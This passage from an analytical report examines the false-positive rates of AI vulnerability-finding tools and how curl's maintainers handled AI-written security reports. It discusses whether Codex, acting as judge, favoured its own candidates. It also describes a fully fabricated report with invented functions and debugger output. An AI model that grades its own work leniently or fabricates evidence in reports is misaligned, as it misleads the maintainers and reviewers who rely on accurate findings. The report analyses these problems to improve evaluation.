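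People then checked 621 of these labels and found 94% correct. The sample had a higher share of the rare "true" labels than the full set, and after adjusting for this the team estimated an accuracy of 98%. If 2% of the labels are wrong, the overall false share of 92% could be off by about two percentage points, so labelling errors can't explain why most candidates were false.

The check also covered Codex's own candidates better than the small sample suggests. The reviewers took up to five "true" and five "false" labels for each tool on each project. Codex never had more than four "true" or two "false" labels on any project, so under this rule people would have checked all 44 of its candidates. (Applied to every tool, the rule yields 197 "true" labels, exactly the number that the team reports checking.)

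The comparison between tools remains somewhat uncertain because the 94% figure covers all of them together, and the paper doesn't break down the roughly 35 wrong labels by tool or by whether they wrongly accepted or rejected a finding. It also doesn't say whether the reviewers saw Codex's verdict before making their own, and a confident explanation can sway a tired reviewer. If five of Codex's 20 "true" labels on C and C++ code were mistaken, its false discovery rate on that code would rise from 9% to 32%.

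The test on known flaws allows a partial comparison because existing datasets supplied the answers. In C and C++, 60% of Codex's candidates and 73% of Claude Code's failed to match a known flaw. On the live projects, Codex judged 9% of its own candidates and 74% of Claude Code's to be false positives. The gap between the two agents was 13 percentage points in the first test and 65 in the second.

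Favouritism is one of several possible explanations for that pattern. In the test on known flaws, a candidate counts as false if it describes a real flaw missing from the dataset, which may have raised Codex's false discovery rate more than Claude Code's. Codex may also have been more selective on live code. Li and colleagues point out that it made 32 tool calls for each candidate it reported, against Claude Code's 21, and infer that it examined each one more carefully. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since Codex made only about half as many tool calls in total and its ratio is high because it reported so few candidates. A second judge from another company would have been a better test for favouritism.

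A "true" label means that Codex, and sometimes one of the researchers, considered the candidate a real vulnerability. It doesn't mean that a maintainer confirmed the vulnerability, and maintainers might have called some of these candidates ordinary bugs.

### Why the candidates were false

Li and colleagues identified eight kinds of mistake from the candidates they had examined by hand. Codex then assigned each of the 5,896 false candidates to one of these eight kinds.

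| Cause | False candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The tool treated harmless code as relevant to the flaw | 3,734 | 63% |
| It didn't follow the code into other functions or files | 861 | 15% |
| It overlooked a safeguard, such as a check or a release of memory | 543 | 9% |
| It followed a path through the program that can't occur | 401 | 7% |
| Other causes | 357 | 6% |

Claude Code's false report of a memory leak in the kernel illustrates the second cause. The function `create_cache` reserves memory and can return early without releasing it. When that happens, the function that calls it, `zs_create_pool`, detects the failure and runs a clean-up routine that releases the memory. Claude Code did not read as far as `zs_create_pool`, and `create_cache` on its own does appear to leak memory.

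The 63% share for the most common cause partly reflects one tool's results and the way causes were sorted. IRIS with GPT-4 made 1,640 of those 3,734 mistakes, mostly by misjudging what Java functions do. The share was 42% among Claude Code's false candidates and 16% among CodeQL's. The sorting method also favours this cause, because many false candidates involve several mistakes and the team recorded only one, checking first whether the tool had picked out the right piece of code. People checked 425 of the assigned causes and agreed with 88% of them.

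A single cause can also produce thousands of false candidates. In gpac, certain functions never return a null pointer when callers use them as intended, so the programmers don't check for one. CodeQL flagged all 4,827 of these missing checks, almost exactly the number of false candidates estimated from the sample for the whole of gpac. A maintainer who knows the convention could dismiss them together, and most of the remaining candidates would be real. Five thousand false candidates with one cause take far less work to dismiss than five thousand with different causes, but the false discovery rate is the same in both cases.

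### RepoAudit's 78% and 7%

In Li and colleagues' test, RepoAudit's precision on live projects was 7%. Its developers had reported 78.4%, according to *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a review of 100 papers by Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026). *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (November 2026), reports that maintainers confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs that RepoAudit reported.

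Li and colleagues used the same model as the original paper, along with the developers' own code and recommended settings, so the model doesn't explain the difference in results. The projects, however, seem to have been very different. RepoAudit cost an average of $2.54 per project in its developers' evaluation and $172.77 in Li and colleagues' test, 68 times as much. This suggests that Li and colleagues' projects had much larger or more tangled code, where a tool has more opportunities to make mistakes.

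A lower base rate would also reduce precision. At 78.4% precision, there are 3.6 true candidates for each false one. Li and colleagues found 30 true and 385 false, or one true for every 13 false, so the ratio of true to false fell 47-fold. The base rate could account for the whole drop only if flaws were 47 times rarer, relative to safe code, in the newer set of projects. LibPNG and Pidgin, the contrasting projects in Guo and colleagues' data, differ 23-fold. The choice of projects could plausibly explain much of the drop, but probably not all of it.

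The types of flaw tested also matter. According to Li and colleagues, RepoAudit's developers had tested its recall on only four known Linux kernel flaws, each contained within a single function. The kernel cases that Li and colleagues used included flaws that a tool can recognise only if it knows the project's own functions. On live projects, RepoAudit reported no memory leaks, and its 7% comes almost entirely from null pointer candidates in bitlbee and gpac.

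Judges can also disagree about what counts as a bug. Suppose a function uses a pointer without checking whether it is null, but no existing code passes it a null pointer. One reviewer might accept this as a bug because a later change could make the program crash, while another might reject it because nothing can go wrong today. Such disagreements could change the figure considerably, but for them alone to bring it to 78%, the original judges would have had to accept 295 of the 385 candidates that Codex rejected.

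The 94% uses another denominator, the bugs that the developers reported to maintainers, and people may have removed doubtful candidates before reporting. All three figures could be correct, but only Li and colleagues' figure comes from people who didn't build the tool and who ran it on the same code as competing tools.

### What research papers report about their failures

Benchmark studies usually publish error rates, because that is their purpose. Papers about finding vulnerabilities do so less consistently. Of the 100 papers that Nie and colleagues reviewed, 32 involve detecting vulnerabilities. According to their lists, 21 of these report precision, recall or F1, which combines the two. One more reports an error rate, and the remaining ten report neither. Eight of those ten instead measure success at a task, such as how often an agent broke into a test system. The count of 21 is generous,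 because a paper can qualify with recall alone or with precision on a benchmark.

Lbath and colleagues rated AI systems by precision, the share of delivered results that the recipient or an independent reviewer judged correct. They chose it over recall because people can check every delivered result. For 25 of the 128 entries in their survey, they found no published rate and estimated one from other evidence, such as fixes that maintainers had accepted. They looked for the best demonstrated performance, so the rates above 90% they cite for several systems aren't typical.

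The security company XBOW has one of the more complete records in the survey. By June 2025, its agent had submitted 1,060 reports through the bug bounty platform HackerOne. The programs that received them had closed 886 and judged 72% of those genuine, leaving about 250 that weren't. But XBOW's staff had reviewed the reports before submission, and the survey doesn't include a count of the candidates they held back.

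Lbath and colleagues recommend that finders "publish how many targets and reports each result comes from". *TitanCA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of targets but not the number of reports. It describes a system from Singapore Management University and the Singaporean government's technology agency that passes code through a series of language models. By March 2026 the system had analysed code from more than 127,000 repositories and found 203 vulnerabilities that the developers confirmed and fixed, 118 of which had received CVEs. The paper also doesn't give the number of candidates or the number of reports that maintainers rejected.

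The omission is odd, because the researchers say they abandoned an early version that produced an "unmanageable volume" of false positives, and they argue that the field should use a score that gives precision more weight than recall. They do publish error rates for one stage, a model that screens functions before a group of other models debates them. Its false positive rate is 20% and its recall is above 77%. If both held with ten safe functions for every vulnerable one, a ratio the researchers describe as typical of real use, about 28% of the functions flagged at this stage would be vulnerable. At Guo and colleagues' rougher figure of one vulnerable function in 500, less than 1% would be. The debate should remove many of the false positives, but the researchers don't report how many remain afterward.

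The team had disclosed more about an earlier part of the same system. *VulCoCo* (2025) describes this component, which looks for copies of known vulnerable code. On a benchmark of artificial copies, half of them safe, its top-ranked match was correct 95% of the time. The researchers then submitted 400 fixes to open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 75 and closed 89, and the other 236 were still pending. Fifteen of the flaws received CVEs. A closed fix isn't necessarily a false positive, since maintainers also turn down fixes for code they no longer support or have already changed. Accepted fixes made up 19% of those submitted and 46% of those decided, but the equivalent rates can't be calculated for TitanCA's 203.

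## How curl's share of genuine security reports fell and recovered

Unlike people who run search tools, who count what their searches produce, maintainers count the reports they receive. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, has published figures on incoming reports since January 2024. A team of seven handles the reports for curl, whose about 176,000 lines of C code run in phones, cars, televisions and servers worldwide.

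Before 2025, the curl team confirmed about 15% of outsiders' reports as vulnerabilities. The share dropped below 5% in 2025 and was back at 15–16% by April 2026, but by then there were several times as many reports, and reporters had used AI to help write nearly all of them.

### The early years of the bounty

curl opened its bug bounty on the HackerOne platform in April 2019. It offered $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, an account of a talk that Stenberg gave at the FOSDEM conference. Stenberg thinks the top prize is why reporters labelled everything critical.

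Stenberg's *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (January 2024) counted 415 reports so far. The team had confirmed 64 as vulnerabilities (15%) and classed 77 as "informative" (19%), which usually meant ordinary bugs. The other 274 (66%) were neither. The false discovery rate was therefore 66% if an ordinary bug counts as a true report, and 85% if only a vulnerability does.

Stenberg hadn't found those rates a burden. Some people hoping for quick money would search the code for suspicious patterns or run a basic scanner and send in whatever they found, but the team could usually spot and discard these reports quickly.

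### The fall in 2025

Stenberg says the decline began in the second half of 2024. Other open-source projects were affected too. In 2024, Seth Larson, who triages security reports for several of them, complained about an increase in reports hallucinated by language models, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026).

By July 2025, about 5% of that year's reports to curl had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, and about 20% were "AI slop", meaning junk that an AI had evidently written (Stenberg, 2025, *Death by a thousand slops*). Six months later, Stenberg put the confirmed share since the start of 2025 below 5% (2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*).

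The obvious AI slop explains little of the fall. Removing it would leave five genuine reports in every 80 instead of every 100, still only 6%. The other 75 included ordinary bugs and what Stenberg called "human slop", bad reports with no clear sign of AI. He suspected that AI had misled many of those reporters too and that they were better at hiding their use of it. That's plausible, but the figures can't confirm it.

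Part of the fall came from a rise in the number of reports. In 2025 curl received a report every 50 hours on average, according to *Nödrop* in the Swedish magazine Elektroniktidningen. That is about 175 in the year, compared with an average of about 88 a year in the bounty's first five years. Doubling the number of reports without adding any real findings would have cut the confirmed share from 15% to about 8%. The number of real findings also fell, from about 14 a year to fewer than nine. Stenberg wondered whether researchers had already found the easy flaws, which would mean the base rate of flaws in curl's code had dropped.

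This barely changed the bounty's cumulative confirmation rate. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) put the total number of reports at almost 600 in September 2025. The team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities by that July and 87 by the following January, so the confirmed share since 2019 was still about 14%. That figure was accurate for the programme as a whole but far too high for the reports arriving in late 2025.

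### A crash that never happened

One of Stenberg's favourite examples of slop reached curl in May 2025. The reporter claimed to have found a new attack on curl 8.13.0 through HTTP/3, the latest version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. HTTP/3 can carry several transfers, called streams, over one connection. The report described a malicious server that makes streams 3 and 7 wait for each other, which would supposedly corrupt curl's memory and crash it.

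The report named the function at fault, described how to set up a test and included demonstration code. It also included output from GDB, a debugger for inspecting programs when they crash. The output showed the contents of the processor's registers, which hold the values it is working on. A copy of the report, BugBoard's *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (2025), has a rule for detecting the attack on a network, advice on hardening other programs and a risk summary that rates the flaw "High".

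The entire report was made up. The function it cited doesn't exist in curl, and the crash doesn't happen. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) told a technical meeting that the debugger session and register contents were also invented. He admitted at FOSDEM that he had wasted far too much time on the report, which the team closed as "not applicable".

A polished report is slow to reject because maintainers have to check every detail. They can search the code for a function in seconds, but failing to find it doesn't prove the report false. The reporter might have got the name wrong, or meant a function in one of the libraries curl relies on. Debugger output is normally good evidence, since it implies that somebody ran the program and watched it fail. A maintainer who can't reproduce the crash may reasonably suspect a difference between their computer and the reporter's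 before suspecting a forgery.

Stenberg had already run into this problem in December 2023, when a user with a decent reputation on HackerOne reported a buffer overflow in curl's WebSocket code. (In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of its reserved memory.) The report was in good English and proposed a fix, and Stenberg thought it better than the average first report. He read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the flaw, then asked the user where it was. The answers contained more hallucinations, and he closed the report that afternoon. An earlier false report had taken him much less effort because its sender mentioned having used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.

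curl's maintainers couldn't safely reject a report just because it was written with AI. Stenberg pointed out that people who aren't fluent in English may use AI to describe a real flaw.

### The end of the bounty

Stenberg tried several remedies before he stopped paying for reports. A form asked reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts. Public ridicule helped, but not enough.

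According to Stenberg's weekly email of 16 January 2026, curl received seven security reports within sixteen hours that week. Some described real bugs, but none was a vulnerability. By then curl had received 20 reports that year, about one every 19 hours. That was already more than double the 2025 pace, before the share of genuine reports began to recover.

The bounty ended on 1 February, and curl also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Stenberg hoped that people would stop sending in made-up flaws once there was no money in it, but on 4 February he wrote that the closure "may not make much difference". Three weeks later, in *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) reported that the flood of reports had "dried out substantially". He didn't know whether the cause was the end of the bounty or the move to GitHub, which might have left some reporters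 unsure where to send their work.

The same post announced that curl would return to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. GitHub had turned out to lack features the team wanted, including two that matter for counting false reports. The team couldn't publish rejected reports or label them as slop for later statistics.

### The recovery from March 2026

Stenberg says the quality of reports improved when curl returned to HackerOne. Slop was no longer a problem in April, he wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), and the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back at 15–16%. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. About another 30% of them described ordinary bugs, according to Elektroniktidningen.

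In May 2026, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May. Later that month, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. The team was so overloaded that it refused all vulnerability reports in July. When it began accepting reports again in August, it received seven in the first week and confirmed one as a vulnerability that week. An AI slop report on 14 August convinced Stenberg (2026) that the era of such reports had "not entirely passed".

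By October, Stenberg was arguing with people who wanted him to ignore AI-assisted reports. In *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), he replied that the reports were "typically accurate and correct", though far too long. curl had received hundreds in the previous few months, all involving AI to some extent. He added that AI, like human reporters, was still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug.

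In November, Stenberg (2026) reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that, on average for the year so far, about 43% of reports had described ordinary bugs and more than 11% had described confirmed vulnerabilities, so more than half had identified a real problem.

| Period | Reports per year at that pace | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to January 2024 | About 88 | 15% | 19% | 66% |
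| 2025 | About 175 | Below 5% | Not given | Not given |
| April 2026 | About 365 to 440 | 15–16% | About 30% | About 55% |
| 2026 up to early November | Not given | Above 11% | About 43% | Below 46% |

The confirmed share in April 2026 was almost the same as in January 2024, but it represented far more vulnerabilities. A share of 15% had once meant about 14 vulnerabilities a year, but at April's pace it meant between 55 and 70. Stenberg expected to publish close to 50 in 2026. This also counts against the idea that researchers had run out of easy flaws in curl in 2025, since outsiders found plenty more once they had better ways of looking.

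The share of reports that were ordinary bugs changed more than the share that were vulnerabilities. It more than doubled between the table's first and last rows, while the share that were neither fell from two thirds to less than half. Citing only the share of confirmed vulnerabilities would miss most of the improvement. The last column may include duplicates of real flaws, so it isn't quite a false discovery rate.

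### What the confirmed share measures

The confirmed share is the number of reports that curl's team accepts as vulnerabilities, divided by all the reports it receives. It is a good guide to how likely the next report is to describe a real vulnerability, but it doesn't measure the precision of any AI model.

The reports come from many people using many tools, and reporters rarely say which ones they used. In 2025 the total also mixed AI-assisted reports with human ones. That problem had largely gone by October 2026, when every report involved AI, but each reporter still decides what to send. The share of genuine reports from Heelan's search of the Linux kernel would have been 100% if he had sent the maintainers only the one new flaw o3 found, and about 2% if he had forwarded all of o3's output.

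Duplicate reports also distort the share, and curl now receives them, as the kernel's security team does. Suppose ten people each report something different and two of the reports are vulnerabilities, a confirmed share of 20%. If the team then receives four more reports of those same two vulnerabilities, and counts only the first report of each as confirmed, the share drops to 2 in 14, or 14%, even though all four added reports are correct.

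The share of genuine reports also depends on who submits them. In early September 2026, most of the reports waiting for the team came from one company, Aisle, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 5 September. If a company like that is careful, the share can rise even if everyone else's reports are no better. Small numbers also make the share unreliable over short periods. In the week before 11 April 2026, the team received seven reports and confirmed one, or 14%, according to Stenberg's weekly email of that date. One more confirmation would have made it 29%.

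The confirmed share also depends on what the team counts as a vulnerability, which isn't always obvious. In his weekly email of 18 April 2026, Stenberg explained that he had confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release the day before, then decided it was "just a bug". By November the team had begun to require more before calling something a low-severity vulnerability. A confirmed share from after that change isn't comparable with April's, so a drop wouldn't necessarily mean that the reports had got worse.

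The share also does not reflect severity, since a serious vulnerability counts as much as a trivial one. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw that could, under difficult conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. According to Stenberg (2026), it was curl's first high-severity vulnerability in almost three years.

### Better tools, no bounty or a different platform

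Three things changed at around the same time. AI tools improved, curl stopped paying for reports, and it left HackerOne and came back.

The platform is the weakest explanation for the recovery. curl received both the slop of 2025 and the good reports from March 2026 onward through HackerOne. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg said that the company did "basically nothing new" that could explain the difference, and that many projects saw the same improvement without using HackerOne. At most, the month on GitHub may have made some careless reporters leave for good.

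The end of the bounty is a more plausible explanation because the timing fits so well. In mid-January curl was still getting batches of reports with no vulnerabilities in them. These batches stopped coming in February, and by April the junk reports were gone. People who had been submitting AI output in the hope of a reward no longer had a reason to, which could explain much of the decline.

Taking away the reward may discourage people who have nothing to report, but it can't explain the rise in genuine reports, because it doesn't help anyone find more flaws. curl confirmed fewer than nine vulnerabilities among its reports in 2025. Even nine would make up 15% of the total only if the number of reports fell to about 60 a year. Instead, the number of reports doubled, and the number of confirmed vulnerabilities rose about sixfold.

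Bounties don't fully explain the slop, either. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid them, but their report volume stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply. At FOSDEM, someone from a project that had never had a bounty told Stenberg that such reports had increased by 600%.

Stenberg credits the good reports mainly to better tools, and signs of the improvement appeared before the bounty ended. According to his weekly email of 19 September 2025, curl received several accurate and detailed reports, most of them from the researcher Joshua Rogers, in the same week as some of the worst slop. By 17 October, the team had worked through 809 possible issues from the AI tools ZeroPath and Aisle and fixed the roughly 15% that were real problems, according to his weekly email of that date. Elektroniktidningen also places the turning point in autumn 2025, when correct AI-generated reports began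 to arrive in large numbers alongside the junk.

Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether other maintainers were also seeing more reports of higher quality, and people from more than twenty projects said yes, including Firefox, Django, Python, Ruby, git, Wireshark, the Linux kernel and the web server Apache httpd. Maintainers of Node.js, the text editor Vim and glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, agreed with him in a separate discussion on LinkedIn. Willy Tarreau, who noticed the same shift as a Linux kernel maintainer, also works on the load balancer HAProxy, where people have reported the same flaw several days in a row.

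Stenberg called his poll unscientific, and maintainers who had noticed a change were probably the most likely to answer, so it supports the direction of the trend but not any particular rate. Still, curl's decision to stop paying can't have improved the reports that Wireshark or Django received. Some of these projects may have lost their own bounties that spring, because the Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, also paused its payouts. A project that kept paying throughout and published the reports it rejected would be the best test of how much the money mattered.

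## What checking reports costs and how that changes a discovery rate

When curl's team confirms 5% of its reports as vulnerabilities, it has to check 20 reports for each one it confirms. If a report takes three hours to check, the vulnerability has cost 60 hours of work. In general, if maintainers confirm a share *p* of the reports they receive and spend an average of *t* hours checking each one, then

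hours per confirmed vulnerability = t / p

Because the formula divides by *p*, raising *p* saves the most time when few reports are genuine. At three hours per report, raising it from 5% to 10% saves 30 hours per vulnerability, while raising it from 50% to 55% saves about half an hour.

### Cheaper discoveries and more work at curl

Three hours per report is an assumption, but a reasonable one. In July 2025 Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four members of curl's security team for 30 minutes to three hours each, which is 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. Three people spending an hour each would take three person-hours.

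| | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | One every 50 hours | One a day |
| Confirmed share | 5% | 15.5% |
| Checking per week | 10 hours | 21 hours |
| Checking per confirmed vulnerability | 60 hours | 19 hours |

The checking time per discovery fell by two thirds, while the total checking time doubled. The true share for 2025 was a little below 5%, so 60 hours per discovery is a minimum. Someone judging the reporters' tools would care more about the time per discovery, but the maintainers had to spend another 11 hours a week checking reports.

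The figures in the 2026 column are probably too low because the checking time per report increased. In his October 2026 slides, Stenberg put the work at "hours to days per issue" and noted that better reports take more time. At six hours per report, April's pace would mean 42 hours of checking a week and 39 hours per confirmed vulnerability. Each report would have to take 9.3 hours to bring the time per confirmed vulnerability back to 60 hours, and the team would then spend 65 hours a week on checking.

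### When genuine reports take longer

A single average hides the difference between rejecting a report and accepting one. A maintainer who accepts a report also has to judge its importance, write a patch, find out when the flaw entered the code, write an advisory and discuss it all with the reporter, according to Stenberg's account from May 2026. Separating the two times gives

hours per confirmed vulnerability = t_confirmed + t_other × (1 − p) / p

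where "other" covers every report that the team doesn't confirm as a vulnerability, including ordinary bugs.

Suppose a confirmed vulnerability takes ten hours and any other report takes two. At 2025's rates, the total would be 48 hours per confirmed vulnerability, including 38 on other reports. At April 2026's rates, it would be 21 hours, including 11 on other reports. But the weekly load would rise from 8 hours to 23, nearly tripling although the number of reports only doubled. Even if every report were genuine, each vulnerability would still take ten hours.

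Some evidence suggests that genuine reports take longer. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (2025) found that bug bounty reports and GitHub advisories took longer to close if they had a CVE, and that 93.9% of maintainers spent more time on flaws with CVEs than on those without. The closing times are weaker evidence than the maintainers' answers because a report can stay open for weeks without anyone working on it.

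Dividing the total hours by the number of vulnerabilities also makes the work look less productive than it is, because fixing ordinary bugs improves the program too. In April 2026, about 45% of curl's reports described either a vulnerability or an ordinary bug. At three hours per report, that is less than seven hours per real problem.

### How long a check takes

Few studies have timed people as they judge security findings. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) timed 24 participants as they used an AI agent's explanations to judge warnings from static analysis, which examines code without running it. Participants took a median of 3.5 minutes from turning to a finding to first stating a verdict.

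Participants took a median of 5.1 minutes on their first finding in a session, then 3.7, 2.5 and 1.2 minutes on the next three. They may have sped up as they learned the task, but each session lasted only 15 minutes, so people were probably hurrying by the end, and the slowest may never have reached the later findings. The 1.2-minute figure is therefore a poor basis for planning a large review.

| What people checked | Time for each | Basis | Time per true result at 5% |
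|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis findings in the user study | 3.5 minutes | Timed | 70 minutes |
| Candidates in Li and colleagues' test of eleven tools | 25 minutes | Total hours divided by candidates | 8 hours |
| Findings from a scan described by Contrast Security | 30 minutes | Assumed | 10 hours |
| Reports to curl in 2025 | 1.5 to 12 hours | Stenberg's estimate | 30 to 240 hours |

The times differ so much mainly because the tasks differ. Participants in the user study only had to give an opinion. Li and colleagues' researchers had to settle on a label but didn't have to fix anything. At curl, several people look at each report, and wrongly rejecting one leaves users exposed. A company that needs the kind of review in the bottom row could be off by a factor of 100 if it estimates its checking costs from the top row.

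### When checking stops paying

Checking is worthwhile only while a confirmed vulnerability is worth more than the work it took to find it among the other reports. If an hour of checking costs *w* and a confirmed vulnerability is worth *V*, the condition is

w × t / p < V, or equivalently p > w × t / V

Contrast Security's estimate implies about $72 an hour, so a three-hour check costs $216. If 5% of reports are confirmed, a vulnerability must be worth more than $4,320 to justify the checking, but if 15.5% are confirmed, the threshold falls to about $1,400.

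The value of a vulnerability is hard to estimate. By July 2025 curl's bounty had paid just over $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities, an average of about $1,100. If that was their average value, checking reports was worth the cost only when more than 19% were genuine, a share curl didn't reach in any period for which Stenberg has published figures. But the reward that the bounty's funders agreed to pay doesn't measure the harm that an attack on billions of installations could do. If a vulnerability is worth $10,000, the break-even share is about 2%, and checking was worthwhile even in 2025.

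Averages are also a poor guide to whether to check the next report. Nearly all of curl's recent vulnerabilities are of low or medium severity, but finding a single serious one could matter more than finding all the rest, and the team can't tell which report describes it without checking.

Stenberg doesn't think curl can stop checking reports. No law requires an open-source project to fix its flaws, but he argued in October 2026 that ignoring real ones because an AI found them would betray curl's users. Some of the maintainers also sell support under contracts that oblige them to keep curl secure.

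### When reports arrive faster than people can check them

The formula *t/p* assumes that someone always has time for the next report, but a small team has a limited number of hours. Once reports fill all of those hours,

confirmed vulnerabilities per week = (hours available × p) / t

Once a team receives as many reports as it can check, receiving more doesn't increase the number of vulnerabilities it confirms. Suppose a team has 15 hours a week, enough to check five reports, and 15.5% of the reports it receives are genuine. It will confirm about three vulnerabilities every four weeks, whether it receives five reports a week or fifty. If other people then send an equal number of worthless reports that take just as long to check, the genuine share, *p*, halves and the team needs eight weeks to confirm three, even though the tools that found the real flaws are as good as before.

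If seven reports arrive each week and the team checks five, 20 unchecked reports will have built up after ten weeks. About three of those describe real vulnerabilities, but the team can't tell which ones without checking. If the team checks reports in the order they arrive, a new one will then wait four weeks.

Delays begin before a team runs out of hours, because reports don't arrive at regular intervals. In a simple textbook model of a queue, reports arrive at random, checking times vary widely and one person takes the reports in order. The average wait before a check begins is then

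t × u / (1 − u)

where *u* is the share of the available hours that checking takes up. With three hours per report and curl's rates, the model gives these waits:

| Hours available per week | Average wait, 2025 | Average wait, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Less than half a day | 1.6 days |
| 22 | Less than a day | 20 days |
| 15 | 3 days | No limit: the queue grows by two reports a week |

A team with 22 hours a week to check reports could have handled 2025's reports comfortably. In April 2026 it would still have had slightly more time than it needed, but the average report would have waited almost three weeks. Doubling the number of reports can therefore make the wait about 25 times as long.

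Unlike the model, real teams work longer hours when the queue grows. The 18 reports that reached curl within 24 hours in May 2026 arrived on a public holiday. At three hours each, they would have taken 54 hours, but the team had assessed most of them by the following Monday. Stenberg explained that the team didn't want to fall behind because it couldn't know when the next such day would come.

Some reports can also be checked ahead of others. When Anthropic's Luna Tong reported curl's high-severity flaw in September 2026, the team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The report included everything needed to reproduce the flaw, so the team could quickly see that it was serious. An urgent label alone would not have helped much, since reporters had been marking everything as critical for years.

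Evidence on delays beyond curl is mixed. GitHub keeps a database of security advisories and reviews some of them. Once it has reviewed an advisory, its tools can warn developers who use the affected software. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026) counted 288,604 advisories in August 2025, of which GitHub had reviewed 23,563, or 8%. GitHub may never intend to review many of the other 92%, so they aren't all waiting for review.

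Lbath and colleagues, however, found no slowdown in fixes for flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes researchers' findings to software makers. In their sample of 1,417 advisories, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. The program gives software makers a 120-day deadline, which probably holds the median steady. The sample also covers only fixed flaws. Lbath and colleagues suggest that whether a report leads to a fix at all depends on how it reaches the maintainers, particularly whether the finder sends selected reports or a large batch.

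### The strain on curl's maintainers

Stenberg normally works about 50 hours a week on curl. In May 2026 he was working more than ever, spending almost all his days on security reports, and his wife raised concerns about his hours for the first time. He was also worried about his teammates, most of whom don't work on curl full time. A teammate might have only three hours a week for the project, and one report could take up all of that time.

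Checking reports takes time away from other work. In June Stenberg apologised to curl's developers for not merging more of their proposed changes before the deadline for the next release. He wrote in his weekly email of 5 June 2026 that security reports had kept him from reviewing them. An hourly rate doesn't include that loss, because nobody counts the features and fixes that a project never gets round to.

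In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the July pause in vulnerability reports would last until 3 August, and that the following release would come two weeks late to leave time for whatever had piled up. Customers with paid support contracts would still get help. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that everyone on the team felt relieved within days. They went back to reviewing features and improving the documentation. One person sent a report to Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it. He didn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the break, but he thought it unlikely.

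The break gave the team a rest but didn't reduce the number of reports for long. By October Stenberg was writing that all the key maintainers felt overloaded and that "something needs to give way". From 26 October, curl required people to report low and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg expected each report to take as much work as before but hoped that more people would share it. In the formulas, the change adds available hours and leaves *t/p* unchanged. But attackers can also read about a flaw before users have the fix.

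Hiring would also add hours, but curl's security team is hard to expand. Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen in April that the work is mostly confidential and needs an unusual set of advanced skills. He didn't expect his teammates to give up their evenings and weekends for it, but several did.

Stenberg also advises anyone with several findings to ask the project how it wants to receive them, perhaps "paced at a slow rate". When Anthropic's scanning service emailed curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities at once in November 2026, he entered them into the public tracker over several days to soften the effect on the team. At three hours each, checking them would take 135 hours, or more than six weeks at April's pace. Spreading them out let the team deal with other people's reports in between, but didn't reduce the total work.

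### Who pays for checking

Whoever sends a report pays very little of the cost of checking it. In his October slides, Stenberg quoted an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a company's 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000. Each finding therefore cost 9 cents to produce and would cost $36 to check, 400 times as much. Contrast has an interest in making this kind of scanning look expensive, and the 30 minutes is an assumption. But even if each check took one minute, reviewing the findings would cost more than ten times as much as producing them.

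A company that scans its own code pays for both the scan and the checking, so it has a reason to stop when the findings are no longer worth checking. Someone who scans curl pays only for the scan. While curl offered a bounty, a person with one correct report in a thousand could still expect to earn about $1 per report at the average reward, far more than 9 cents. If each report took three hours to check, curl's team would have spent 3,000 hours per vulnerability.

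Reporters can lower *t* for the maintainers by doing some of the work themselves. Stenberg asks for a short introduction written by a human, a reproducer, a proposed patch and the earliest affected version. If the reporter leaves out the reproducer, the team has to make one, because it needs a test for the fix. AI tools have made good reproducers much easier to produce, but they have also made reports hundreds of lines long, so maintainers use part of the time they save on reproducing flaws to read the longer reports.

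The companies that build curl into their products could also pay, and Stenberg has repeatedly asked them to. During the July break, only customers with support contracts could get help with security problems, which gave companies a clear incentive to sign up. No new customers did, and Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried.

Another possibility is to charge a fee for each report and refund it if the report is sound, as people suggested for curl in 2025. A small fee might have been enough. With a 5% chance of an average reward of $1,100, a report was worth about $55 to its sender, so senders would have lost money on average if they had forfeited a $60 deposit 95% of the time. Stenberg agreed that a fee would reduce the number of reports but thought it hostile for a project that tries to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it.

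### A penalty for false reports in the AI Cyber Challenge

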